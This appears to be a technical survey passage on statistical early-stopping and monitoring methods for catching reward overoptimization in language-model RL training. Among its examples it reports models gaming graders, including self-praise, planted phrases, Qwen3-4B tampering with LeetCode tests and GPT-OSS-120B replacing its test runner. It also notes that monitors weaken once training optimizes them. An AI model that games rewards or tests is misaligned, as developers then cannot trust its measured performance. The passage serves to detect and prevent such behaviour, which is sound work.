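The simplest rule stops training after a set number of consecutive falls in the evaluation score. EvalStop, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, stops a run after two falls in a row, keeps the best checkpoint, and frees the computers for other jobs. The team considered more sophisticated methods but preferred a rule that operators could easily understand, since they only have to decide how many bad evaluations in a row they will tolerate.

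In the simulated cluster, 80 percent of the 200 jobs were reinforcement learning runs, and 60 percent of those runs declined after a peak. The rule stopped only 1.5 percent of the healthy runs, and 98 percent of the runs it stopped were declining. It reduced the share of computing time spent training past the peak from 34.5 to 26.9 percent. Another rule, which stopped runs when the training loss leveled off, caught only 38 percent of the declining runs and stopped 25 percent of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both.

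The results worsened as the team added noise to the evaluation scores. In runs that declined, these scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

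Precision also depends on how common declines are. At the default noise level, it was 89 percent when only a fifth of the reinforcement learning runs declined.

Requiring two falls was a compromise. Stopping at the first fall ended 127 jobs, although only about 96 were declining, so at least about 31 of the stops were false. Waiting for three falls ended only 57 jobs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic training curves, and they describe a test on records of real runs as the main validation still missing. The low rate of false stops also depends on how they simulated healthy runs. Apart from noise, quality in those runs rises until the end, so it appears to fall twice in a row only if noise outweighs the real gains both times. Many real runs level off, and noise can then produce two falls in a row more easily.

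### False stops on a plateau

If gold reward is flat and the noise in each evaluation is independent and equally large, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The chance of a false stop is then the fraction of orderings that would trigger the stopping rule.

Five scores have 120 possible orderings. The rule stops the run if three successive scores are in falling order, and such a sequence can begin at the first, second or third score. Three given scores are in falling order in one sixth of the orderings, or 20, so the three starting points give 60. Some orderings appear in this total more than once:

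- The sequences starting at the first and second scores both fall when the first four scores fall in order, which happens in 5 orderings.
- The sequences starting at the second and third scores both fall in another 5, counted the same way.
- The sequences starting at the first and third scores both fall only when all five scores fall in order, which is 1 ordering. In that ordering, all three sequences fall.

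Therefore, 60 − 5 − 5 − 1 + 1 = 50 of the 120 orderings trigger the rule, and the chance of a false stop is 42 percent. For ten scores, the same method gives 2,806,759 of 3,628,800 orderings, or 77 percent.

| Looks at a flat run | Stopped by two consecutive falls | Stopped by three consecutive falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 8% |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 64% |

The rule was applied about six times in each simulated run. It would have stopped about half of the healthy runs if they had been flat instead of rising.

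Grading more prompts reduces the noise but doesn't help on a plateau, because the calculation depends only on the order of the scores, and small chance differences produce falls as often as large ones.

The rule does much better on a run that rises quickly and has a short peak. In the running example, suppose graders score 1,000 new answers at every whole-number distance. The table compares the results with those of the ten-look rule, which also requires grading 1,000 answers from a reference checkpoint at each look.

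| Stopping point | Two consecutive falls | Ten-look rule |
|---|---|---|
| d = 5 or earlier | 2% | 0.5% |
| d = 6 | 35% | 5% |
| d = 7 | 44% | 48% |
| d = 8 or later | 19% | 47% |
| Average share of peak gain at the stop | 87% | 82% |
| False stops in ten looks at a flat run | 77% | 5% |

Counting falls uses half as many grades here and stops sooner, but only because the curve has no plateau. A developer rarely knows beforehand whether a run will have one.

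One fix is to count a fall only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two scores. On a flat run, any three successive scores then trigger the rule 0.4 percent of the time instead of 17 percent, and the chance of a false stop over ten checks drops from 77 percent to about 3 percent. With this change, more grading helps because it reduces how large a fall must be to count. However, a slow decline may never produce two large enough falls in a row.

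### CUSUM

A better way to detect small declines is to add up how far the score has fallen, not just count the falls. E. S. Page published such a method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954 for monitoring factory production. Applied to a training run, it has four steps:

1. At each look, measure how far the new checkpoint is below the reference checkpoint, in standard errors.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the fall worth detecting.
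3. Add the result to a running total. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
4. Stop the run when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose a fall of one standard error is worth detecting, so the allowance is 0.5, and the threshold is 5. If the falls at five looks are −0.4, 0.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.3 standard errors, the totals are 0, 0.4, 2.1, 3.4 and 5.2, and the run stops at the fifth look. No single fall reached 2.57 standard errors, so the run would have continued under the ten-look rule.

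Setting negative totals to zero keeps earlier progress from hiding a later decline. The total stays near zero while the model is better than the reference, so a decline doesn't first have to offset a large negative total.

Two measures describe how well such a rule works: the average run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of looks before the rule stops a run that has not declined, and the detection delay, which is the number of looks the rule takes to detect a decline. Lengthening one usually lengthens the other. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives average run lengths for CUSUM with these settings and for a chart that reacts only when a single measurement is at least three standard errors from its target.

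| Lasting change, in standard errors | Single-look chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 looks | 465 looks |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a lasting change of one standard error about four times as quickly as a single-look chart, with fewer false alarms. The single-look chart is quicker for changes of three standard errors or more, because CUSUM usually has to add up two or three results.

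Both charts detect changes in either direction. A developer who tests only for falls roughly doubles CUSUM's average time to a false alarm, to about 930 looks. The chance of a false stop in a run with 30 looks is then about 3 percent. But a lasting fall of half a standard error takes an average of 38 looks to detect, longer than the whole run. Lowering the threshold to 4 would shorten this delay to about 27 looks, but would also reduce the average time to a false alarm to about 340. A decline that small calls for grading more answers at each look. Grading four times as many would halve the standard error, so the same decline would equal one full standard error.

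No rule detects a decline fastest for every possible starting time. The statistician Gary Lorden therefore proposed minimizing the worst-case average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Later work that Veeravalli and Banerjee review proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion when the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Gold reward usually falls gradually and by an unknown amount, so the proof makes CUSUM a sensible choice for a training run but does not show that it is the best one.

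### Betting against the current checkpoint

Setting CUSUM's thresholds requires knowing the noise fairly well. A newer family of methods needs weaker assumptions and lets the developer check after every grade. Its basic tool is the e-process, which works like the wealth of someone betting against a hypothesis.

Here the hypothesis is that the current checkpoint is at least as good as the reference, so raters prefer its answer at least half the time. A bettor starts with one dollar. Before each comparison, the bettor stakes 10 percent of their current wealth, at even odds, on the reference's answer winning. The wealth is multiplied by 1.1 if it wins and by 0.9 if it loses. If the current checkpoint wins with probability p, the average multiplier is

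0.9p + 1.1(1 − p) = 1.1 − 0.2p

When p is at least one half, this is at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money while the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that the checkpoint has become worse.

Ville's inequality gives a stopping rule based on the wealth. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. A developer who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false stop can therefore end the run when the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20 dollars. The 5 percent limit covers the whole run, however often the developer checks.

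If the true win rate is 45 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.45 ln 0.9 + 0.55 ln 1.1 = 0.0050

per comparison. To reach 20 dollars it has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 600 comparisons. At a win rate of 40 percent, the best stake is 20 percent of the wealth, the growth rate is 0.0201, and detection takes about 150 comparisons. Doubling the size of the decline thus cuts the delay to a quarter. These are averages, and in the first case the delay has a standard deviation of about 490 comparisons.

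A bettor who stakes 20 percent when the true win rate is 45 percent tends to lose money slowly, because the wins don't quite make up for the losses. At a win rate of 40 percent, a 10 percent stake takes about 200 comparisons, compared with 150 for a 20 percent stake. A developer who doesn't know how large the decline will be can split the starting dollar equally between the two stakes and add up the winnings. The total reaches 20 dollars if either half grows fortyfold, which takes about 740 comparisons at a 45 percent win rate and 180 at 40 percent.

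Being able to check at any time reduces power somewhat. Koning and van Meer compare tests of the same modest effect with up to 100 observations. A conventional test that waits for all 100 detects the effect 91 percent of the time. A sequential betting test detects it 79 percent of the time even when it uses the true effect size, and 47 percent when it has to estimate the size as data arrive. Power is lower partly because a betting test that falls short of the threshold leaves some of the permitted error unused. Brannath and Fischer point out that clinical adaptive designs aim to use all of it, whereas an e-process keeps open the option of collecting more data.

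### Confidence sequences

The same betting method can estimate how far quality has fallen. Each possible win rate is assigned a bettor who bets that the true rate is different. The rates whose bettors have not yet reached 20 dollars form a 95 percent confidence sequence. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate throughout monitoring, not just at one planned check.

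After 1,000 comparisons with results near an even split, an ordinary 95 percent interval extends about 3.1 percentage points to either side of the estimate. A confidence sequence designed to be narrowest around that sample size extends about 4.8 points. The extra width makes it harder for the developer to show that any decline is smaller than some tolerable amount.

A confidence sequence assumes the rate it estimates stays constant, so a developer should start a new one for each checkpoint. Comparing sequences with different starting points can also reveal a change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes methods of this kind, which can detect a shift from any average to any other and so are useful when the developer cannot say in advance what a healthy score would be. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026)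 also covers cases where the distributions before and after the change are not separated in advance.

### Why early losses delay detection

The bettor's wealth can carry over from one checkpoint to the next. The hypothesis then becomes that every checkpoint so far has been at least as good as the reference, and each bet remains fair under that hypothesis even though the model keeps changing. But the bettor loses money while training improves the model.

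Suppose newer checkpoints beat the reference 60 percent of the time over 500 comparisons. With a 10 percent stake, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by about 0.025 per comparison on average, so a starting dollar shrinks to less than four millionths of a dollar. If the win rate then drops to 45 percent, the bettor has to recover those losses before reaching 20 dollars, and detection takes about 3,100 more comparisons instead of the 600 it would take starting from one dollar.

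The solution is to start a new one-dollar bet at every look and keep the old ones running. A bet that starts when the decline begins has no earlier losses. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed this approach and gave two ways to combine the bets. The first adds up the wealth of all of them, and the second takes the largest. If L is the factor by which the current look's grades multiply each bet, the updates are

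new sum = L × (old sum + 1)

new maximum = L × max(old maximum, 1)

The second formula is CUSUM with multiplication instead of addition, because a new bet replaces any bet that has shrunk below one dollar. In this invented example, the model improves for three looks and then declines.

| Look | Factor L | Single bet from the start | Largest restarted bet | Sum of restarted bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
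| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.08 | 32 | 58 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.8 | 320 | 587 |

At the sixth look, the single bet is still worth less than the dollar it started with, while both restarted versions have grown very large. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both versions use the same threshold, because the sum is never smaller than the maximum and so never crosses the threshold later.

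One test of the approach used the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. The test treated an average margin of −1 point or lower as normal and looked for a rise above +1, with a threshold that allowed, on average, at most one false alarm per 1,000 games. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. It did not require the margins to be independent or identically distributed, which is useful in training because the distribution of scores can change as the model does.

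### A different guarantee

Restarting weakens the guarantee because each new bet is another chance to win by luck. If monitoring continued forever, a false alarm might become certain. With a threshold of b, the method guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least b steps. This guarantee requires a process whose average value, if no decline has occurred, is at most the average number of steps taken, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. Shin and colleagues call such a process an e-detector.

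A rule with a long average run length can still raise frequent false alarms early on. If a rule stopped half of all healthy runs at the first look and the other half at look 399, its average run length would be 200, but it would be useless for a run with ten looks. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors avoid this problem, because their chance of a false alarm within t looks is at most t/b, where b is the alarm threshold. To limit the total chance to 5 percent over ten looks, b should be 200.

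The higher threshold adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the required growth. At a 45 percent win rate, the restarted version then needs about 1,060 comparisons from the start of the decline. A single bet would need 600 if it happened to start when the decline did, but 3,100 if it had already lost money during the rise.

A developer must choose what counts as a step, and starting new bets only at each look is far more efficient than starting them at every comparison. With new bets at every comparison, a threshold of 200 guarantees an average of only 200 comparisons before a false alarm, which is a fraction of one look. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm to 5 percent over ten looks of 1,000 comparisons would require a threshold of 200,000, and detecting a decline to a 45 percent win rate would then take about 2,400 comparisons.

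Another option is to divide a single starting dollar among all the bets. This restores the original guarantee, a 5 percent limit on ever raising a false alarm, at a threshold of 20. With ten planned looks and ten cents for each, it is equivalent to the previous version. If the run has no fixed end, later bets have to start with less and less money. If the bet at look k starts with 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars, the bet at look 30 starts with about a tenth of a cent and takes about 1,960 comparisons to detect a win rate of 45 percent. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

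Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early, using two rules with different guarantees against false alarms. The first rule tested whether the relationship between a model's scores and repayment had fallen below a set limit. It multiplied evidence from a fixed start and had at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second rule compared confidence sequences started in successive months and guaranteed an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. For a model that had not been updated since 2015, the second rule signaled a downward change in April 2018, while the first never signaled.

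The two rules disagreed mainly because one tested whether the relationship had weakened, which it had, and the other tested whether it had fallen below the limit, which it had not. The same problem arises during training if gold reward is compared with a reference checkpoint that is too old. In the running example, gold reward declines after its peak but doesn't fall below its level at d = 2 until after d = 7, so no test against the d = 2 checkpoint should signal before then. Restarting the bets doesn't remove the need for a recent reference.

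Xu also found that the weaker guarantee can be very conservative. In simulations of 144 months with no real change, the restarted rule raised a false alarm in only 6 to 7 percent of cases, far fewer than expected from an average of one every 20 months.

### Slow and sudden declines

CUSUM and restarted bets have an advantage over a fixed boundary in detecting slow declines, such as those in the rubric-trained runs, if the developer checks often. They add up evidence across checks, so a drop of one standard error at each check counts toward detection, whereas a fixed boundary ignores it every time.

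The advantage is small or absent when there are few looks and the decline speeds up. In the running example, the ten-look boundary has an even chance of stopping the run at d = 7. Suppose a developer instead uses restarted bets on the difference between each pair of scores, with stakes suited to the fall at d = 7 and a threshold of 200 dollars. After 1,000 pairs at d = 7, a new bet has typically grown to about 28 dollars. It reaches the threshold about 200 pairs into the look at d = 8. The fixed boundary is quicker here because it uses almost the whole error allowance on ten planned tests, while the betting method gives up some speed so that the developer can check at any time.

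A sudden switch to an exploit causes a large fall between one look and the next, so the schedule of looks matters more than the choice of statistic. A fixed boundary will usually detect the fall at the first look afterward, while restarted bets can detect it partway through that look. If the current checkpoint wins only 20 percent of comparisons, a bettor with a 10 percent stake reaches 200 dollars after about 96 comparisons, and the developer can cancel the remaining grades.

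Counting consecutive falls works poorly when the score collapses between two evaluations and then stays low. The collapse is the only real fall, and the next score is equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower, so half the time the counter resets to zero and the ruined run continues. Any rule that counts falls should therefore also stop the run after a single very large one.

A developer can also combine CUSUM with a strict single-look threshold, for example, allowing a 4 percent chance of a false stop from the running total and another 1 percent from the threshold. The combined rule reacts to a collapse as soon as a boundary would and still accumulates evidence of a slow decline.

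The delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so extra protection against false stops adds fairly little delay. At a 45 percent win rate, halving the permitted error rate adds about 140 comparisons.

### Irregular looks

Developers often add evaluations when something seems wrong or skip them when graders are busy. Stopping after a set number of consecutive falls in the score works badly with this irregular timing. When evaluations are close together, the model has little time to improve between them, so more of the differences in score are due to noise. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, evaluating every 5 percent of the run instead of every 15 percent raised the savings from 10 to 24 percent of planned computing. But a run in which quality stays flat would then have about 20 evaluations and a 97 percent chance of a false stop.

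CUSUM's average time to a false alarm is a number of looks, so taking twice as many looks over the same run gives about twice as many false alarms. The allowance in step 2 is set for looks of about equal precision, so the developer has to adjust it if some looks use fewer grades.

With fresh labels, a fixed boundary can include extra looks within its total error allowance. A single e-process needs no adjustment for extra looks, and the developer may look whenever they like, even in response to earlier results, as long as they set each stake before seeing the grade it applies to. For restarted bets, Ramdas shows that the limit on false alarms can depend on the number of samples collected instead of the time elapsed. Only the looks the developer takes then use up the allowance, one share each.

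### Correlated noise

Zhang and colleagues warn that correlated evaluation noise would probably increase their rule's false stops, but that depends on the kind of correlation. If the developer reuses the same prompts and every pair of checkpoints is equally correlated, the shared noise doesn't change the order of the scores, so the chance of a false stop on a plateau is still 42 percent for five looks. If the noise instead drifts, so that neighboring checkpoints have more similar errors than distant ones, falls in the score tend to cluster. In the extreme case where each score equals the previous one plus an independent random step, the chance of a false stop is 50 percent for five looks and 83 percent for ten.

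CUSUM is more vulnerable to reused prompts because they add the same sampling error to its running total at every check. The average time to a false alarm can then be far shorter than the published figure.

An e-process remains valid under some kinds of dependence, but only if every bet is fair given everything the developer has already seen. Reusing prompts breaks this condition. Suppose two checkpoints would each win half of their comparisons over all possible prompts, but the current one wins only 46 percent on a particular set of 400. If later checkpoints win and lose on the same prompts, every look counts the same sampling error again as evidence of a decline.

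With a 10 percent stake, the bettor makes money on any set where the current checkpoint wins less than 47.5 percent of the time. Chance alone produces such a set about 16 percent of the time with 400 prompts. With enough looks, the wealth would reach 20 dollars on all of those sets, so the false alarm rate would be about three times the promised 5 percent limit. Larger prompt sets reduce the problem, but a bettor who adjusts the stake to past results would make it worse by exploiting smaller imbalances.

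Using new prompts at each look makes the test fair again. A developer who cannot do this is safer with a fixed schedule of looks and a boundary based on the Bonferroni correction, which works however the looks are correlated.

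## Rules that need few or no gold labels

The ten-look rule can use 20,000 graded answers per run. At five minutes per answer, that is about 1,700 hours of expert time, and many teams could pay for only two or three gold evaluations. These teams could set a limit before training, using a one-time calibration such as HedgeTune or a KL budget based on the amount of preference data. Several research groups have instead looked for warning signs in data the run already produces, such as proxy scores and answers.

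### Stopping when proxy gains become too small

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that uses no gold labels during training. Before training, the developer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

Suppose a model can give only four answers to a prompt. Its policy is a list of four probabilities, and each reward is a list of four scores. The average reward rises fastest when the probabilities move in the direction of the scores, after subtracting the mean score so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically. In longer tasks, the policy's list instead contains how often it takes each action in each situation.

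Suppose the angle is at most θ, and training moves the model from policy A to policy B. The theorem states that B could be worse than A for some true reward within that angle exactly when

(proxy reward of B − proxy reward of A) / (distance from A to B) < G sin θ

Here G is the largest possible proxy gain per unit of straight-line distance between the two lists. The developer stops at the first step that meets this condition.

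A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction gains proxy reward at a rate of G cos φ. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so its angle to the step is at most φ + θ. The step cannot lower true reward as long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ. Training can start with φ at zero, but the probability of a bad answer cannot fall below zero. Each time one reaches that limit, the policy has to turn further from the proxy's direction.

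In the earlier example, the starting model writes four answers equally often, with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gold scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1. The angle between the two rewards is 51 degrees and G is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.73.

| Stage of training | Average proxy score | Average gold score | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.50 | 1.00 | |
| First answer eliminated | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.24 |
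| Second answer eliminated | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Third answer eliminated | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The rule stops training once the model no longer writes the first answer, because the next stage would gain only 1.41 per unit. Gold reward peaks at that point. A developer who wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.58, and training would continue until the whole gain in gold reward had disappeared.

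The rule guards against every true reward within the angle, so it can also stop too early. If the gold scores had matched the proxy scores exactly, stopping at the same point would give up more than two fifths of the possible gain. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves toward a goal. They had created both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. With early stopping, it never declined. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was generally smaller when the angle was small.

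This is a lot to give up. In the running example, a run that overshoots the peak by a factor of two loses 39 percent of its gain. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend their rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

### Why the angle is hard to know for a language model

For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle equals the correlation between proxy and gold scores when every possible answer counts equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. A developer can measure the correlation only on answers that some model writes.

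If that correlation were 0.9, the angle would be 26 degrees, and training could continue until the proxy reward was rising at 44 percent of its fastest possible rate. If it were 0.7, the cutoff would be 71 percent. The measured angle will probably be too small, because Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and a sample from the starting model contains few of those.

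Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the real angle exceeds the assumed limit, true reward may in the worst case fall as far as it would with no stopping rule. A limit that is too large only makes the rule stop sooner than necessary.

The distance is also hard to measure because it depends on how much each answer's probability has changed, and most long answers never appear twice in a sample. A developer could instead plot proxy gain against the optimization distance d, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

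### Forecasting when the proxy levels off

A simpler rule depends only on the proxy's rate of improvement. In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In each run, reward rose slowly, then quickly, and began to level off after about a fifth of one pass over the data. By then the models had made 70 to 80 percent of their total gain.

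They propose stopping when the gain over the last k steps is a small enough share of the gain since the start. If reward began at 0.20, was 0.59 fifty steps ago and is 0.60 now, that share is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5 percent. A developer with a cutoff of 5 percent would stop. To forecast the plateau, they suggest

R(t) = R_plateau × (1 − e^(−t / M^0.3))

where t is the training step and M is the model's size. This curve is steepest at the very start, so it cannot reproduce the slow first phase that they describe, though they report a close fit near the plateau.

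Stopping when the proxy reward's gain per step becomes small can save computing time, but it cannot detect overoptimization, because the proxy is still rising when overoptimization begins. In Yang and colleagues' largest medical run, gold reward peaked around step 240 while the proxy continued to climb. The rule also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the gain per step, even though the proxy is no less trustworthy. Karwowski and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by dividing the gain by the change in the policy.

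### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for a warning sign in how far the trained model's answers were from the starting model's. They trained a reward model that compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers, keeping information that helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest, and measured the distance between the compressed answers.

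They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's answers normally vary in each direction. Suppose each answer were described by only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An answer 2 above average on the first number and average on the second would be unremarkable, since about 80 percent of the starting model's answers would be farther out. An answer 2 above average on the second number and average on the first would be four standard deviations out, and only about 3 in 10,000 answers would be farther.

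One team flagged an answer as an outlier if fewer than 1 percent of the starting model's answers would be expected to be as extreme, and tracked the share of outliers during training. This share is sensitive to small changes. An unchanged model should produce about 10 outliers in 1,000 answers, and 20 would be more than three standard errors above that.

In runs with four language models, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply when reward hacking appeared. The team also used this share to end training early in a test with Llama 2 7B on two sets of prompts. GPT-4 judged the results substantially better than those of the full run, and better than those of a run with a KL penalty. The description of the test does not specify the share at which training ended, so another team would have to choose its own threshold.

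More outliers show that the answers have changed, as expected during training, but not necessarily that they have become worse. The evidence linking outliers to poor quality comes from GPT-4, which labeled answers as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. A fluent answer that flatters the user or gets a fact wrong has none of these faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would be an outlier. The method also requires this particular kind of reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer can still train against an ordinary reward model and use the special one only for monitoring, as Miao and colleagues did in their early-stopping test.

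### Disagreement among reward models

An answer that exploits a flaw in one reward model may not score highly under another. Suppose five reward models give a sound answer scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and give an exploitative answer 5.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The exploitative answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. But its minimum is lower, 1.5 against 1.8, and so is its average minus half the variance, 1.70 against 1.99.

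Coste and colleagues trained language models on both of these cautious scores, using five reward models trained on the same comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

They used disagreement to shape the reward, not to end a run. A developer could also plot the average variance at each step, without collecting more labels, and treat a rise as a warning. This would detect only errors that the reward models do not share. In the experiment, a larger model supplied the preference labels, and in some runs the team reversed a quarter of them at random. Random mistakes affect each reward model differently. But if human raters consistently prefer longer answers, all five reward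 models will learn that preference and continue to agree as the answers get worse.

### Finding hacking in the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had an AI agent search training logs for signs of hacking. To know when hacking actually began, they built CHERRL, an environment that let them plant a known bias in the grader. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. The team dated the onset of hacking by combining two signs: a widening gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the spread of the feature among high-scoring answers.

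Qwen3-4B learned to hack in six of the eight such set-ups in which it was trained. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, counted how often a suspicious feature appeared, and narrowed down the step at which that count began to rise sharply. The team also tested a monitor that judged each step separately.

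| Task and planted bias | Actual onset (step) | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Following instructions, specific words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

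The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 4 to 82 steps. The step-by-step monitor missed the same three cases with or without access to the scores. A friendly blessing looks harmless in a single answer, and only a comparison of answers over time shows that it has become routine. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs but dated its onset less accurately. One placed an onset at step 158 instead of step 460.

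Six successes out of six are encouraging, but an agent with a true detection rate of only 61 percent would achieve them about one time in 20. The main results cover only runs in which hacking occurred, so they don't provide a false alarm rate. Because the agent compares early and late checkpoints, its errors show how accurately it can date hacking in a log, but not how soon it would raise an alarm during training.

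The experiment also suggests which biases a model will exploit first. For each bias, the team measured how strongly the rewarded feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the stronger the association, the earlier hacking began. With three runs per task, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 36. A developer who suspects a particular bias could make the same measurement, but would need some gold labels to identify the good answers.

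### Predicting hacking before training

SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, forecasts hacking before a run starts, so it has prediction errors rather than a detection rate. It estimates when hacking typically begins and can also rank training set-ups by risk. Across the eight unseen set-ups, its predicted order correlated at 0.85 with the real one, compared with 0.67 for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

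The team then used the simulator to choose the order in which a model sees its training problems. In real runs, the four chosen orders delayed the point at which hacking became dominant by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders, and accuracy before that point was slightly higher. One of the standard orders put the most hackable problems first, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller.

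To schedule gold evaluations, a developer needs to know how early hacking might begin as well as when it typically begins. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which hacking would dominate a fifth of runs. The simulator's error on this prediction was 7.9 percent by their measure, compared with 8.3 percent for estimates from five real runs, a much smaller advantage than it had for the median. The simulator still needs no runs of the planned set-up, but the team tested it on only two known loopholes.

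### Limiting the new model instead of stopping

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, leave the training run alone and limit how far the finished model may depart from one already known to be safe. The method works as follows:

1. The developer collects answers from the safe model, labels those that break a rule, and chooses a tolerable violation rate, α.
2. The method caps how much more likely any answer may become than it was under the safe model, starting with a very strict cap.
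3. It estimates the violation rate under that cap by giving more weight to labeled answers that the capped model would write more often. It also adds an allowance for the possibility that the next answer breaks the rule.
4. It loosens the cap until the estimate would exceed α.

In use, the system draws answers from one of the two models and rejects some so that the rest follow the capped probabilities. The expected violation rate is then at most α plus a term that is small if no single labeled answer has much effect on the chosen cap.

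For example, suppose the safe model uses a certain style in 10 percent of its answers and the new model uses it in 80 percent. Serious errors occur in 20 percent of answers in that style and in 1 percent of the others. The new model would make serious errors in 16 percent of its answers. With a tolerance of 5 percent, and ignoring sampling error, the method would allow the style in at most 21 percent of answers.

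The labels come from the safe model, so the developer does not need a new set for every checkpoint. The cap also limits exploits nobody has anticipated. But with few labels, the developer can justify only a strict cap. If none of 1,000 labeled answers breaks the rule and the tolerance is 5 percent, the allowance in step 3 means that no answer can become more than about 53 times as likely as before. Qwen3-4B, which tried to tamper with its LeetCode tests in 0.09 percent of answers before training, could do so in at most 4.7 percent under this cap.

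The same cap keeps the KL divergence below ln 53, or about 4 nats. In the running example, a checkpoint at that divergence has 81 percent of the peak gain. Gold reward peaks at 20 nats, and allowing that much divergence would require more than nine billion labeled answers.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues had a small language model design simulated biological sequences, some of which were invalid. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80 percent. A moderate cap reduced that share and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The researchers did not test the method on overoptimization. It controls only the violations that the developer labels, so a model could stay within its limit while its answers became less helpful.

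### When a warning sign becomes another proxy

All these experiments tested failures that the researchers already knew how to recognize. Real exploits can be stranger, as when GPT-OSS-120B replaced the program that ran its tests. An agent that reads the logs might detect this, but a reward model that sees only the final answer would not. A slow decline may go undetected if the answers stay close to the starting model's style and the reward models all miss the same flaw.

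A warning sign can also lose its value if training optimizes it. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the outlier distance from the reward to discourage unusual answers. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 model trained with this penalty in 39 percent of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16 percent, with the rest tied. But after such training, a low share of outliers is weak evidence that the model isn't over-optimizing the reward, because the model was rewarded for keeping that share low. The same is true of disagreement among reward models once it affects the reward.

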